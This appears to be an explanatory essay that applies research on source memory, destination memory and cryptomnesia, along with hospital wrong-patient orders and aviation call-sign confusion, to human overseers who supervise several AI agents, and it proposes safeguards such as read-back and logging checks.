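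An overseer with several agents is more like the overhearers, who had to tell two other people apart, than the addressees. An addressee only had to decide whether an idea had come from their partner or from themselves, and people have extra clues about their own part in a conversation. Guessing would give the overhearers a score of 50%. Corrected for guessing, their score is about 80%, compared with about 15% for the Harvard students who chose among six speakers.

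Several differences between the experiments probably contribute to that gap. In the conversations, there were only two speakers, each with a distinct voice, face and place in the room. Much of what they said was also about themselves. In one exchange, a student asked whether his partner supported the Boston Bruins and learned that he was a Canadiens fan. Anyone who remembers that remark probably knows something about the person who made it, so the content helps to identify the speaker, whereas a statement about a connection limit is not tied to an agent in this way.

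The delay was also short, since people finished writing within about an hour of the last conversation. The overseer of the online shop had to answer after a week. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite their earlier study of two-person conversations, in which people recalled, after a week, 12.7% of what their partner had said. That is about half of the 22.9% that addressees recalled in the new experiment, although the participants and topics were different. These figures measure memory for what was said, so they do not show how much memory for who said it would fade over a week.

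The form of the test probably matters most. In free recall, people choose what to write, and the ideas that come to mind are usually the ones they remember best. The 90% applies only to the 12% of ideas that overhearers recalled, so it does not show how well they would have done if the researchers had read out every idea and asked who said it.

A pessimistic calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an overhearer names the right speaker for 90% of the ideas they can recall and guesses between the two speakers for all the others. Their score over the whole conversation would be

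0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.55

That is barely above chance. The true figure would probably be higher, because people can recognise much that they cannot recall, and recognising a statement will sometimes remind them who said it. Still, the calculation shows that people who are 90% accurate in free recall can do poorly when someone else chooses the questions. Metzger and colleagues' near-chance result for websites came from that kind of test.

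Recall also varied widely among overhearers, from less than 0.5% of a conversation to 38%. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues add that overhearers might do better with surprising or important statements, or when they realise they may have to report what they heard. Overseers might likewise remember the source of an alarming message better than the source of a routine one.

### What to expect with six text streams

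An overseer reading six similar text streams is mostly in much the same position as the website readers. But their own exchanges with the agents, such as an argument about a plan, resemble taking part in a conversation. Messages between agents, which the overseer skims while working on something else, are closer to what the chess players overheard.

Overseers will therefore probably remember well which agent said what in a few exchanges, but be close to guessing for most routine reports, such as the fourth of nine similar progress notes.

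How far to trust a memory also depends on how it comes up. An overseer who writes in a handover note that the search agent warned about slow queries has chosen to mention something that came to mind unprompted, as the people in the conversation experiment did. But when a colleague chooses the item, by asking which agent changed the connection limit, the overseer may answer even if the memory is weak, so that answer needs checking against the log more than the note does.

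These expectations rest on experiments with human speakers, voices, coloured squares and websites. The closest studies of AI still leave out part of the overseer's situation. Metzger and colleagues' participants read websites and did not direct any agents. *The AI Memory Gap* asked people to separate their own contributions from an AI's, rather than pick one agent out of six. In the robot study that used freezes, participants said what each machine was doing at that moment, not which one had reported something earlier. To measure source memory directly, researchers could have people supervise several agents, later ask them which agent had told them what, and check their answers against the logs.

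### When one agent passes on another's result

In a group of agents, the one that reports a result is often not the one that produced it. For example, the test-suite agent runs the tests and tells the checkout agent that they passed, and the checkout agent tells the overseer. The overseer then has to remember two sources, the agent that delivered the message and the agent that did the work.

The checkout agent can write "I ran the tests and they pass", which would be false here, or "the test-suite agent says the tests pass", or simply "the tests pass". The last is a bare assertion, a statement with no indication of how the speaker knows.

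In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) studied how people treat these differences between human speakers. Participants imagined everyday situations, such as missing a basketball game and asking two brothers how it went. The brothers gave contradictory scores. Each introduced his score with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that", or just stated it.

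In the first experiment, 427 participants rated how much they believed each speaker on a six-point scale. They rated speakers who began with "Somebody told me that" about 1.7 points lower than speakers who made bare assertions. Ratings for bare assertions and for statements that began with "I saw that" did not reliably differ. When participants learned that both speakers had been wrong, they blamed the one who had only passed on a claim about 1.5 points less than the one who had asserted it.

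The next two experiments tested memory for the wording. After rating the statements, participants solved 50 simple sums and then took a surprise test in which they saw each statement without its introduction. They had to say whether the speaker had claimed to have seen the event, claimed to have heard about it, or given no source. Participants guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

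| What the speaker had said | Correct, 183 participants | Correct, 159 participants | How the wrong answers divided in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw that" | 68% | 67% | 70% no source, 30% told |
| "Somebody told me that" | 64% | 58% | 53% no source, 47% seen |
| Bare assertion | 56% | 56% | 86% seen, 14% told |

When participants misremembered a bare assertion, they nearly always remembered it as an eyewitness report. Combining the figures gives a rough estimate that this happened with nearly four in ten bare assertions. Participants forgot that a claim was second-hand about as often, and in around half of those cases they remembered it as an eyewitness report.

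Mahr and Csibra argue that the error begins when people hear the statement. If a speaker describes an event they could have witnessed and says nothing about how they know, listeners assume that the speaker was there. If people were just answering "seen" whenever they had forgotten, they should have done the same for second-hand claims, but wrong answers there divided about evenly. Participants were also more likely to remember a statement as seen if they had believed it more strongly at the start.

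The participants were judging brothers and other human speakers, and they only had to remember the type of claim, not who made it. People may make different assumptions about software. But an overseer who reads "the tests pass" from the checkout agent has a similar reason to assume the agent ran them, since it has the tools and has mentioned no one else.

An overseer who makes this mistake searches the wrong log during an investigation. If the tests missed a fault, the overseer may look for the test run in the checkout agent's history, find nothing, and suspect that agent of inventing the result, when the run is actually in the test-suite agent's log. The result may also have been accurate when the test-suite agent ran the tests but out of date by the time the checkout agent passed it on, if another agent had changed the code in between.

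Forgetting that a claim was second-hand can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the test-suite agent and the checkout agent both tell the overseer that the tests pass. If each ran them independently, and each run misses a particular fault 10% of the time, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If the checkout agent is only repeating the test-suite agent's result, the tests were run once and the chance is still 10%. An overseer who remembers that two agents reported success, but forgets that one was repeating the other, will be much more confident than the evidence justifies.

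## Giving each instruction to the right agent

Overseers can forget which agents they have already told something. This is a failure of destination memory, the memory for whom one has told what. They can also make a slip of selection, sending a command to the wrong agent even when they remember which one should get it, for example by typing into the wrong window.

In both cases the overseer usually gets the content right, because they are thinking about what to say and paying little attention to who will receive it. A slip can also lead to a memory error. An overseer who means to warn the migration agent but types the warning into the checkout agent's window will probably remember warning the migration agent.

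### Forgetting which agent was told

*Destination Memory* (Gopie and MacLeod, 2009) compared memory for telling with memory for being told. Sixty students went through 50 facts, each paired with a photograph of a different famous person. Half read each fact silently and then told it to the photograph. The others saw the photograph first and then read a fact that the person was supposedly telling them. In a surprise test, the students saw 40 pairs of a face and a fact, half of them reshuffled. The first group said whether they had told that fact to that person, and the second group said whether that person had told it to them.

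Two more experiments, with 40 and 48 students, used only the telling task. One compared general facts with personal ones, such as the student's zodiac sign. In the other, half the students said the famous person's name before telling that person the fact.

| Experiment | What the students did | Accepted true pairs | Accepted reshuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received facts | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
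| 1 | Told facts | 74% | 30% | 0.44 |
| 2 | Told general facts | 75% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 2 | Told personal facts | 64% | 43% | 0.21 |
| 3 | Told facts | 69% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 3 | Said the name, then told the fact | 76% | 26% | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, both groups recognised the facts equally well, but the students who had told the facts were worse at connecting a fact with a face. Gopie and MacLeod argue that speakers attend to themselves and to producing the message, which leaves less attention for linking it to the listener. If so, talking about oneself should weaken memory for who was told what, and saying the listener's name should improve it. The later experiments found both effects.

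The first experiment is weaker evidence than the other two. Students who received facts saw each face before they had anything else to think about, while those who told facts already had a fact in mind when they saw the face. This difference in order may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain the later results, because everyone in those experiments told facts.

Pinto and Albuquerque (2023), in *The influence of information generation on destination memory*, also found worse destination memory for personal facts than for familiar proverbs. In a further experiment with 31 people, generating part of a proverb before passing it on made no significant difference. Pinto and Albuquerque note that nobody had directly tested where people's attention was, so the explanation based on attention remains an inference.

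A similar result appeared when people had real conversations instead of talking to photographs. Fischer, Schult and Steffens (2015), in *Source and destination memory in face-to-face interaction*, ran two experiments modelled on speed dating, with 53 and 89 participants. Pairs took turns completing phrases with personal information. Participants were better at remembering who had told them something than whom they had told, but they remembered the information itself better when they had said it themselves. An overseer may therefore clearly remember giving an instruction but be wrong about which agents received it.

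Other evidence suggests this weakness depends on the circumstances. Lindner, Drouin and colleagues (2015), in *Source and destination memory*, had people read sentences to two examiners and listen to sentences from them. Destination memory was significantly worse than source memory in only one of three experiments, the one that made speaking more mentally demanding. Writing an instruction while other agents wait for answers is probably closer to that experiment than to the other two.

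Choosing which agent receives an instruction may help an overseer remember who got it. Gopie and MacLeod describe earlier work by Marsh and Hicks, in which people remembered giving an object to one of two fictitious people better than receiving one, apparently because giving involved a decision. An overseer who chooses which agent will handle the data migration may likewise remember that assignment well. Repeating a general rule to each agent in turn involves no such choice.

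Distinctive recipients are also easier to remember. In the review *Destination memory*, El Haj (2023) lists the recipient's familiarity and distinctiveness among the factors that influence destination memory. Pinto and Albuquerque mention a study in which adding a distinctive feature to a face improved destination memory. The six shop agents have very few distinctive features.

### A restriction that only four agents received

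Suppose the overseer of the online shop decides that no agent may write to the live database until a backup has finished. They type the rule into the windows of the checkout, search, stock and accounts agents. Then the test-suite agent asks for permission to install a package. The overseer deals with that request and never sends the rule to the test-suite agent or the migration agent.

By noon the overseer remembers typing the rule several times and believes all six agents have it. When the migration agent asks to run its next step, the overseer approves, assuming the agent would not ask to break a rule it had been given. The step writes to the live database while the backup is still running.

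The experiments give a rough idea of how easily this could happen. Each reshuffled pair contained a fact that the student had told to someone else, and in the first experiment the students accepted 30% of these pairs. If the overseer were equally likely to make this mistake about each untold agent, and the two mistakes were independent, the chance of being wrong about at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.30)² = 0.51

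The real figure could be higher or lower. The students told each fact to only one face, while the overseer gave the rule to four agents, which may make it harder to notice the two who weren't told. But the overseer had to keep track of only six agents, compared with the students' 50 faces.

The same students also made the opposite mistake, denying 26% of the pairs they had told. This matters less for an overseer, because repeating a restriction takes a few seconds. Repeating a command can be riskier. An agent that receives "raise the connection limit by 50" twice may raise it by 100, whereas "set the connection limit to 200" has the same result however many times the agent receives it.

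A restart can produce the same gap even when the overseer's memory is correct. If the stock agent crashes and the overseer starts a new instance for the same task, the overseer will remember giving "the stock agent" the rule, but the new instance may not have it.

Starting each message with the agent's name might help the overseer remember who received it, just as saying the famous person's name helped the students. If a rule applies to every agent, it is safer to send it to all of them in one message and add it to the instructions that new instances receive. The overseer can then resolve any doubt by checking a log of which instances received each message.

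### Sending a command to the wrong agent

Hospitals have measured slips in which people select the wrong item, and they have done so on a large scale. Clinicians order drugs and tests through an electronic health record, and an order they enter in the wrong record goes to the wrong patient. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) distinguish slips, unintended actions such as clicking on the wrong drug, from lapses, such as forgetting to withhold a drug after an abnormal test result.

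Researchers find wrong-patient orders by looking for a pattern called retract-and-reorder. A clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and within the next 10 minutes places the same order for a different patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170, or 76%, were wrong-patient orders. They used the pattern to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

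Wrong-patient orders averaged about 1,300 per hospital. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested nine a year at an average hospital. The university puts the measured rate at 58 per 100,000 orders and says one in six clinicians placed an order for the wrong patient during the year. An overseer who rarely remembers sending a command to the wrong agent shouldn't therefore conclude that it rarely happens.

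From interviews held soon after the errors, Spector and colleagues report that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders and clicks on an adjacent name in a list for 10.6%. Clinicians described switching to another record to deal with an interruption and then placing the original order without switching back. Earlier studies, which used focus groups and surveys, had attributed these errors to clicks on an adjacent name.

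The same sequence could happen with agents. An overseer is about to tell the migration agent to undo its last change when the checkout agent asks a question. The overseer opens the checkout window, answers, and types "undo the last change" there. They knew throughout which agent they wanted but did not check which window was active.

### What reduced wrong-patient orders

The retract-and-reorder measure lets researchers test remedies on millions of orders. Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm. Another had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. A control group did neither.

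Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one or four open records at a time. Two other studies examined patient photographs without random assignment. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, used about 2.6 million orders from a Boston emergency department. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, used orders from a children's hospital system.

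The table gives odds ratios. For events this rare, an odds ratio of 0.60 means about 40% fewer errors, and 1.00 means no difference.

| Remedy | Type of study | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity with one click | Randomised trial | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Re-enter the patient's identity | Randomised trial | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) |
| One open record, compared with up to four | Randomised trial | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) |
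| Photograph in the record, emergency department | Observational | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) |
| Photograph in the record, children's hospitals | Observational | About 0.60 |

Re-entering the patient's identity has the best evidence. It probably works better than a click because a person can click without reading but has to think about who the patient is to type their initials and age. Saying the famous person's name may have helped Gopie and MacLeod's students for a similar reason.

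In the 2019 trial, limiting clinicians to one open record made no measurable difference to the error rate. A weakness of the trial was that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. But in the emergency department they had several open in nearly two-thirds of sessions, and the error rates were still almost the same, at 157.8 per 100,000 sessions with the limit and 161.3 without it.

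Limiting clinicians to one open record also caused new problems. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) describe clinicians getting round the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. Their revision of the American safety guide for health records no longer recommends the limit.

The photograph results look as strong as those for re-entry, but they are harder to interpret. Salmasian and colleagues counted 133 events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without. The sickest patients were less likely to have photographs. Clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient errors with these patients, so the imbalance should have made photographs look less useful than they were.

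The trend over time is less encouraging. After the hospital began its photograph campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month, or 26 points over a year. If the photographs caused the whole difference between 186 and 133 errors per 100,000 orders, that rise should have cut the overall error rate by about 14 per 100,000. The published trend is a fall of 0.189 a month, or about two over the year. Unless the paper misstates the units, other differences between patients with and without photographs may explain much of the gap between their error rates.

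Some evidence also supports using more distinctive names. Hospitals often gave newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University describes a before-and-after study in which a 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%.

### Similar call signs

Air traffic controllers, like overseers of agents, send instructions to several recipients whose names can look or sound alike. The UK Civil Aviation Authority and its partners analysed 482 reports of similar call signs from 1997 in the *Aircraft Call Sign Confusion Evaluation Safety Study* (2000). Someone was confused in 217 cases, and the other reports described a risk of confusion. In three of the 482 cases, aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed.

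Two-thirds of the reports involved call signs from the same airline, 84% involved only numeric call signs, and 43% involved call signs that ended in the same two characters. The 84% figure does not prove that numbers are riskier than letters, because airlines traditionally used their flight numbers as call signs. But agent names such as "shop-agent-14" and "shop-agent-24" would resemble each other much as the call signs in these reports did.

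Call-sign confusion has remained a problem in aviation. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Close Calls* (2006) describes a study of 535 communication incidents in European airspace. Similar call signs contributed to 33% of them, more than any other factor. According to EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 25*, airlines reported more than 800 cases of call-sign confusion between 2018 and 2022. Some reports linked the confusion to aircraft leaving their assigned altitude or wrongly entering a runway. These totals depend on what people choose to report, so they don't give an error rate as the hospital measure does.

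Sending an instruction to the wrong agent can cause two errors. *Similar Call Signs*, an aviation safety article, explains that a controller who uses the wrong call sign may clear the wrong aircraft to do something and also fail to clear the right one. Similarly, if an overseer sends "undo the last change" to the checkout agent instead of the migration agent, the checkout agent may undo good work while the migration agent leaves the bad change in place. An overseer who discovers the mistake has to deal with both agents.

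Controllers were confused in 99 of the 217 British cases, and only the flight crews were confused in the other 118. Pilots share a radio frequency, so they can act on a message meant for someone else. A message typed into one agent's window normally reaches only that agent, but agents that take instructions from a shared chat channel can make the same mistake as the pilots.

Read-back, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller checks it, is one of aviation's two main defences. Runway Girl Network's *UK CAA finds many aviators don’t meet ICAO’s English standards* describes a report that found errors among both pilots and controllers in repeating instructions and checking the repetition. Incident reports are a poor guide to how often read-back succeeds, because people seldom report a mistake that they corrected at once.

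The other defence is to keep similar call signs apart before the flights take off. *Call Sign Confusion*, another aviation safety article, advises airlines to avoid similar call signs within the company and to consider mixing numbers with letters. An airline cannot solve the problem alone because it does not control other airlines' call signs, so the British study recommended a central unit. EUROCONTROL offers software that looks for conflicting call signs. An organisation that names its own agents has an easier job because it can check each new name against the names of agents already running.

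### What would carry over to agents

The remedy most worth trying is to have the overseer type the name of the intended agent before sending a command that is hard to undo. The console would block the command if the name didn't match the agent in the active window. It should not show the agent's name beside the text box, because the overseer could copy it without thinking.

Making overseers type the agent's name before every message would be a mistake. Salmasian and colleagues warn that interruptions slow people down and that people pay less attention to alerts they see repeatedly. An overseer who types a name two hundred times a day may soon type whatever name is on the screen. The check makes more sense for commands that delete data, release software to customers or grant new permissions.

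The hospital evidence does not support limiting an overseer to one open window. Such a limit would also make comparing agents harder, and people might find workarounds, as the clinicians did. Distinct names are easy to add and could plausibly help, although the evidence for them comes from newborns and aircraft. Pictures are less certain to help, because an overseer would first have to learn which picture belongs to which agent, whereas a clinician can compare a photograph with a patient they have met.

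Agents can also read instructions back, stating their name, their task and exactly what they are about to change before they act. This will work better if the overseer's instruction names its target. "Undo the last change" makes sense to any of the six agents, so the wrong one may obey. If the checkout agent receives "undo the change to the connection limit", it can reply that it made no such change. Short approvals such as "yes, go ahead" are especially risky because they contain nothing to check.

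### Finding misdirected commands in agent logs

An organisation that logs instructions could measure these slips by adapting retract-and-reorder. For each instruction, the log must record the overseer, the agent instance, the time, the text, and the time of any retraction. Pressing stop, deleting a queued message or typing "ignore that" would all count as retractions.

Suppose an overseer sends instruction i to agent a_i at time t_i and retracts it at time r_i. The script then looks for a later instruction j from the same overseer that meets four conditions:

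- a_j ≠ a_i (it goes to a different agent)
- r_i − t_i ≤ 10 minutes (the retraction came quickly)
- 0 ≤ t_j − r_i ≤ 10 minutes (the new instruction soon followed)
- the two texts are the same or nearly the same

For example, an overseer tells the checkout agent at 14:02 to remove an index from the orders table, presses stop at 14:03, and sends the same instruction to the migration agent at 14:04. The script flags the two instructions as a probable slip.

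The hospital version leaves out batch orders and computer-generated orders, so the agent version should leave out messages to all agents and messages between agents. Matching the text will be harder because hospital orders come from standard forms, while an overseer may reword an instruction the second time. The script must therefore use a measure of similarity, and someone has to check by hand how similar two texts should be to count as a match.

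Some flagged pairs will not be slips. The overseer may have moved the job because the checkout agent was busy or had misunderstood it. To identify such cases, Spector and colleagues telephone clinicians within six hours and ask open questions, such as why they changed the order. Two clinicians then classify each event independently and count doubtful ones as false alarms. A team could ask its overseers about flagged pairs the same afternoon.

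If 40 pairs turn up among 30,000 instructions and overseers confirm that 30 of the pairs were slips, the slip rate is 100 per 100,000 instructions.

The 10-minute limits are only a starting point. Spector and colleagues give an example for a related error, orders with the wrong frequency. Extending the time allowed for cancelling from 5 to 30 minutes raised the number of events from 6,184 to 13,186, while the share of checked events that were real errors fell only from 88% to 86%.

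Time also matters more with agents than in hospitals. The hospital measure counts near misses, which clinicians correct before the order reaches the patient. At the speeds that Long and colleagues cite, a coding agent can write more than 20,000 tokens in ten minutes, so it may carry out the wrong command before the overseer stops it. The script should record what the agent did between the command and the retraction, since stopping the agent does not undo that work.

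Testing a remedy would probably take months, even for a busy team. At the hospital rate of 58 errors per 100,000, an overseer who sends 200 instructions a day would send one to the wrong agent about every nine working days. A trial would need about 135,000 instructions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. Ten overseers would take more than six months to send enough instructions for both groups. Nobody knows whether overseers make these errors at the hospital rate, so the first step is to measure how common they are.

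Retract-and-reorder finds only the slips that overseers notice and correct. It misses the warning that went to the checkout agent if the overseer still believes the migration agent received it. It also misses the restriction that reached only four agents, because the overseer never retracted anything. In both cases, a script can list the agents each rule applies to and flag every running instance whose log lacks that rule.

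## Telling one's own ideas, edits and checks from the agents'

Overseers propose changes, rewrite agents' plans and check results themselves, and a week later they may have to tell those contributions apart from the agents'. If a colleague asks who suggested a new connection limit, for example, the overseer has to remember whether the idea was their own or an agent's.

People generally remember their own ideas better than other people's, which psychologists call the generation effect. They also remember more of the thinking behind their own ideas, which helps them recognize those ideas as theirs. These advantages shrink when people have thought hard about someone else's idea, as overseers do for much of the day.

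### Claiming someone else's idea

In 1989, the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the three-stage experiment that most laboratory research on cryptomnesia has followed. Groups of four students first took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to list only their own examples, and finally named new ones that nobody in the group had given. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's summary of the results. In the second stage, 75% of the students listed at least one example that wasn't theirs, and in the third, 70% gave at least one old example as new.

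Those figures count people who made at least one mistake, so they overstate how common the error was. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) puts the rate in the third stage at 9%. Brown and Murphy also required a fixed number of answers, so some students may have filled the last spaces with answers they doubted. Most later recall experiments let people leave blanks, and people still made these errors.

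An overseer could make both kinds of error. They may claim an agent's idea as their own, telling a colleague that they designed the data migration when they only approved it. They may also mistake an old idea for a new one, and propose raising the connection limit after forgetting that the migration agent proposed it last week and a colleague turned it down. They might then find the idea in the agent's old plan and conclude that they and the agent had reached it independently.

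In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower replaced the human partner with a computer. People took turns with it to find words in four puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They made substantially more errors than Brown and Murphy's students. This shows that people make the error with computers too, but not that they take ideas from computers more readily than from people, because the task had changed along with the partner.

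Elliman describes a 1995 experiment by Marsh and Landau in which half the participants found their own solutions first and saw the computer's 20 minutes later, while the other half saw the computer's first. The first group claimed more of the computer's solutions as their own. An overseer who sketches an approach, hands the task to an agent and reads its plan 20 minutes later is in much the same position as the first group.

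### Editing an agent's plan

Editing an idea makes people more likely to claim it as their own. In a study by Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, groups of four thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Each person then worked out improvements to a quarter of the group's ideas, pictured and rated another quarter, heard another quarter again, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, people were more likely to claim another person's idea if they had improved it. Picturing an idea did not have this effect, although it helped people recall their own ideas just as much as improving them did.

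*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) reports that improving an idea once can triple how often people later claim it as their own, and improving it twice can raise this up to 13-fold. Perfect and Stark ran two further experiments, with 27 and 29 students in groups of four. The first again used everyday objects, such as bricks and paper clips, and the second asked students for ways to improve their course, university, city centre and social life.

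For some ideas, each student wrote three improvements to suit themselves, and for other ideas, three to suit someone aged 65 or over. They pictured a third set of ideas and ignored the rest. Each treatment covered four of the student's own ideas and 12 from the other three people. A week later, the students listed their own ideas, having been told not to guess.

| Experiment | What the student did with the ideas | Own ideas recalled, out of 4 | Others' ideas claimed, out of 12 | Share of listed ideas that were others' |
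|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1.41 | 0.26 | 15.6% |
| 1 | Pictured them | 2.81 | 0.50 | 15.6% |
| 1 | Improved them for themselves | 2.37 | 1.37 | 36.6% |
| 1 | Improved them for an older person | 2.37 | 1.35 | 36.2% |
| 2 | Nothing | 1.69 | 0.62 | 26.8% |
| 2 | Pictured them | 2.38 | 0.66 | 21.7% |
| 2 | Improved them for themselves | 2.24 | 1.59 | 41.5% |
| 2 | Improved them for an older person | 2.28 | 1.59 | 41.1% |

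After students improved a set of ideas, well over a third of those they listed as their own had come from someone else. They claimed only 11% to 13% of the other people's ideas they had improved. The share on their lists was much higher partly because each set held three times as many ideas from other people as from the student. An overseer who reads far more proposals than they make could end up with a list containing an even larger share of ideas that weren't theirs.

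Perfect and Stark argue that working out how to improve an idea leaves much the same traces in memory as thinking of it. In this and earlier work, they tested three other explanations:

- **Extra detail.** Picturing an idea that someone else had already improved did not increase claims to it, so the added detail is not enough.
- **Quality.** Students told that judges had rated an idea highly were no more likely to list it as their own. The number of improvements they had made did matter.
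- **Personal relevance.** Students claimed ideas they had improved for an older person about as often as ideas they had improved for themselves.

In *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, a review of two decades of research, Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) also favour source monitoring as the explanation for cryptomnesia.

Suppose the migration agent submits a 12-step plan and the overseer reworks every step. At the rates in the table, the overseer would claim one or two of the steps as their own ideas a week later. If they had only read the steps and pictured the results, they would claim about one step for every two such plans. These estimates are rough. Overseers often revise a plan more than once, which should raise the rate, but changing one number in a step probably has less effect than writing three improvements to it.

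Spending ten minutes on a plan may therefore help the overseer remember the plan, and perhaps which agent submitted it, while making it harder to remember who thought of each step.

Trying to credit ideas correctly doesn't prevent these errors. When Stark and colleagues offered participants money for leaving out other people's ideas, improving someone else's idea still led people to claim it as their own. According to Elliman, 75% of the participants listed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody earned the reward.

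### Giving one's own ideas away

People also credit their own ideas to someone else. Most cryptomnesia experiments cannot detect this because participants are asked to recall only their own ideas. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked participants to recall their partner's ideas as well.

In the first experiment, 40 students worked in pairs, taking turns to think of words that began with letters such as BE or TH. After three minutes of Sudoku, each student recalled their own words for half the letter pairs and their partner's words for the other half. In the next experiment, another 40 students named examples of categories such as fruit and sports. Half of them tried to recall their own answers and half their partner's, after a day and again after a week.

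| Delay | Partner's answers, as a share of the "own" list | Own answers, as a share of the "partner's" list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| 1 day | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 week | 13.4% | 30.6% |

After a week, students asked to list their own answers gave an average of 17.3 correctly and added 3.25 of their partner's. Students asked to list their partner's answers gave only 10.1 correctly and added 6.5 of their own. Students put more of their own answers than their partner's on the wrong list because their own came to mind more easily whichever list they were writing, so these errors don't mean that people are generous with their ideas.

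Counting errors by who gave each answer, rather than by which list it was on, removes most of the difference. After a week, students put 27.3% of their own recalled answers on the wrong list (6.5 out of 23.8), compared with 24.3% of their partner's (3.25 out of 13.35). Hollins and colleagues found no reliable bias in either direction when they counted this way. An overseer's list of the agents' proposals is therefore likely to contain a larger share of errors than the list of their own, even if they are equally likely to misplace any idea they recall.

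In another experiment, students wrote down everything that came to mind and marked which answers they thought belonged on the list. After a week, those trying to recall their partner's answers thought of more of their own (39.7) than of their partner's (32.3). They rejected most of their own but still attributed 12.2 to the partner.

Students also credited their partner with answers that neither of them had given. In the experiment with separate lists, after a week, they put on average 4.85 such answers on the partner's list and 2.35 on their own. An overseer may similarly credit an agent with a proposal that nobody made.

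Editing seems to change how people misattribute ideas. Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones in which people credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas. The reverse was true for ideas they had worked on improving. An overseer might therefore blame the migration agent for a connection limit that the overseer had suggested in passing, and take credit for a backup schedule that the agent proposed and the overseer rewrote.

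### Ideas and sentences written with a chatbot

*The AI Memory Gap* tested this kind of confusion with an AI system. The researchers recruited 184 adults in Britain and the United States, three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

In the first session, each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They entered five ideas for each problem, in one to three keywords, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for half the ideas and half the sentences, so everyone produced all four combinations: their own or AI-assisted ideas, each with their own or AI-assisted sentences. For AI-assisted work, they had to paste in the chatbot's words and could edit them only by deleting. For their own work, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

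About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, 40 from the first session and 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had expected questions about the earlier ideas.

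| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 85 | 91.5% | 86 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79 | 89.2% | 83 |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80 | 80.0% | 83 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 80 | 79.0% | 83 |

People were worst at remembering the source of AI ideas that they had explained in their own words. They were correct 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they claimed about 62% of these ideas as their own. An overseer who writes up an agent's proposal for colleagues is doing a similar kind of explaining.

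Writing a sentence about an idea is a way of developing it, so the result fits the experiments on improving ideas. But people may also have inferred the source of the idea from the sentence, since the test did not include the original keywords. Who wrote the sentence affected their answers about as much as who had the idea. They said an idea was theirs 92% of the time when both the idea and the sentence were theirs, 64% when only the idea was, 62% when only the sentence was, and 21% when neither was.

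In the researchers' multinomial processing tree model, people had a 0.86 chance of recognising an old sentence. When they recognised one, their chance of remembering the source was 0.39 for the idea and 0.62 for the sentence. When they could not remember, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. An overseer who guessed the same way would lean towards crediting the agent with the text and themselves with the idea.

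Those estimates are averages over all four combinations. According to the model, people should have identified AI ideas correctly about 65% of the time:

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.65

That is far above 37.7%, so the averages hide how badly people did with AI ideas in their own words.

People had little sense of when they were wrong. They rated their confidence at 80 for these ideas, only five points lower than when they had done everything themselves. When both the idea and the sentence were their own, they were about 11 points more confident in right answers about the idea's source than in wrong ones. For AI ideas they had put in their own words, the difference was less than one point. At the end, people also overestimated their overall accuracy, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

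*Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia* (Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre, 2003) found that people were less confident about ideas they had wrongly claimed than about their own, but were still very sure that a large proportion of the wrongly claimed ideas were theirs. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to who proposed a plan that the overseer has rewritten.

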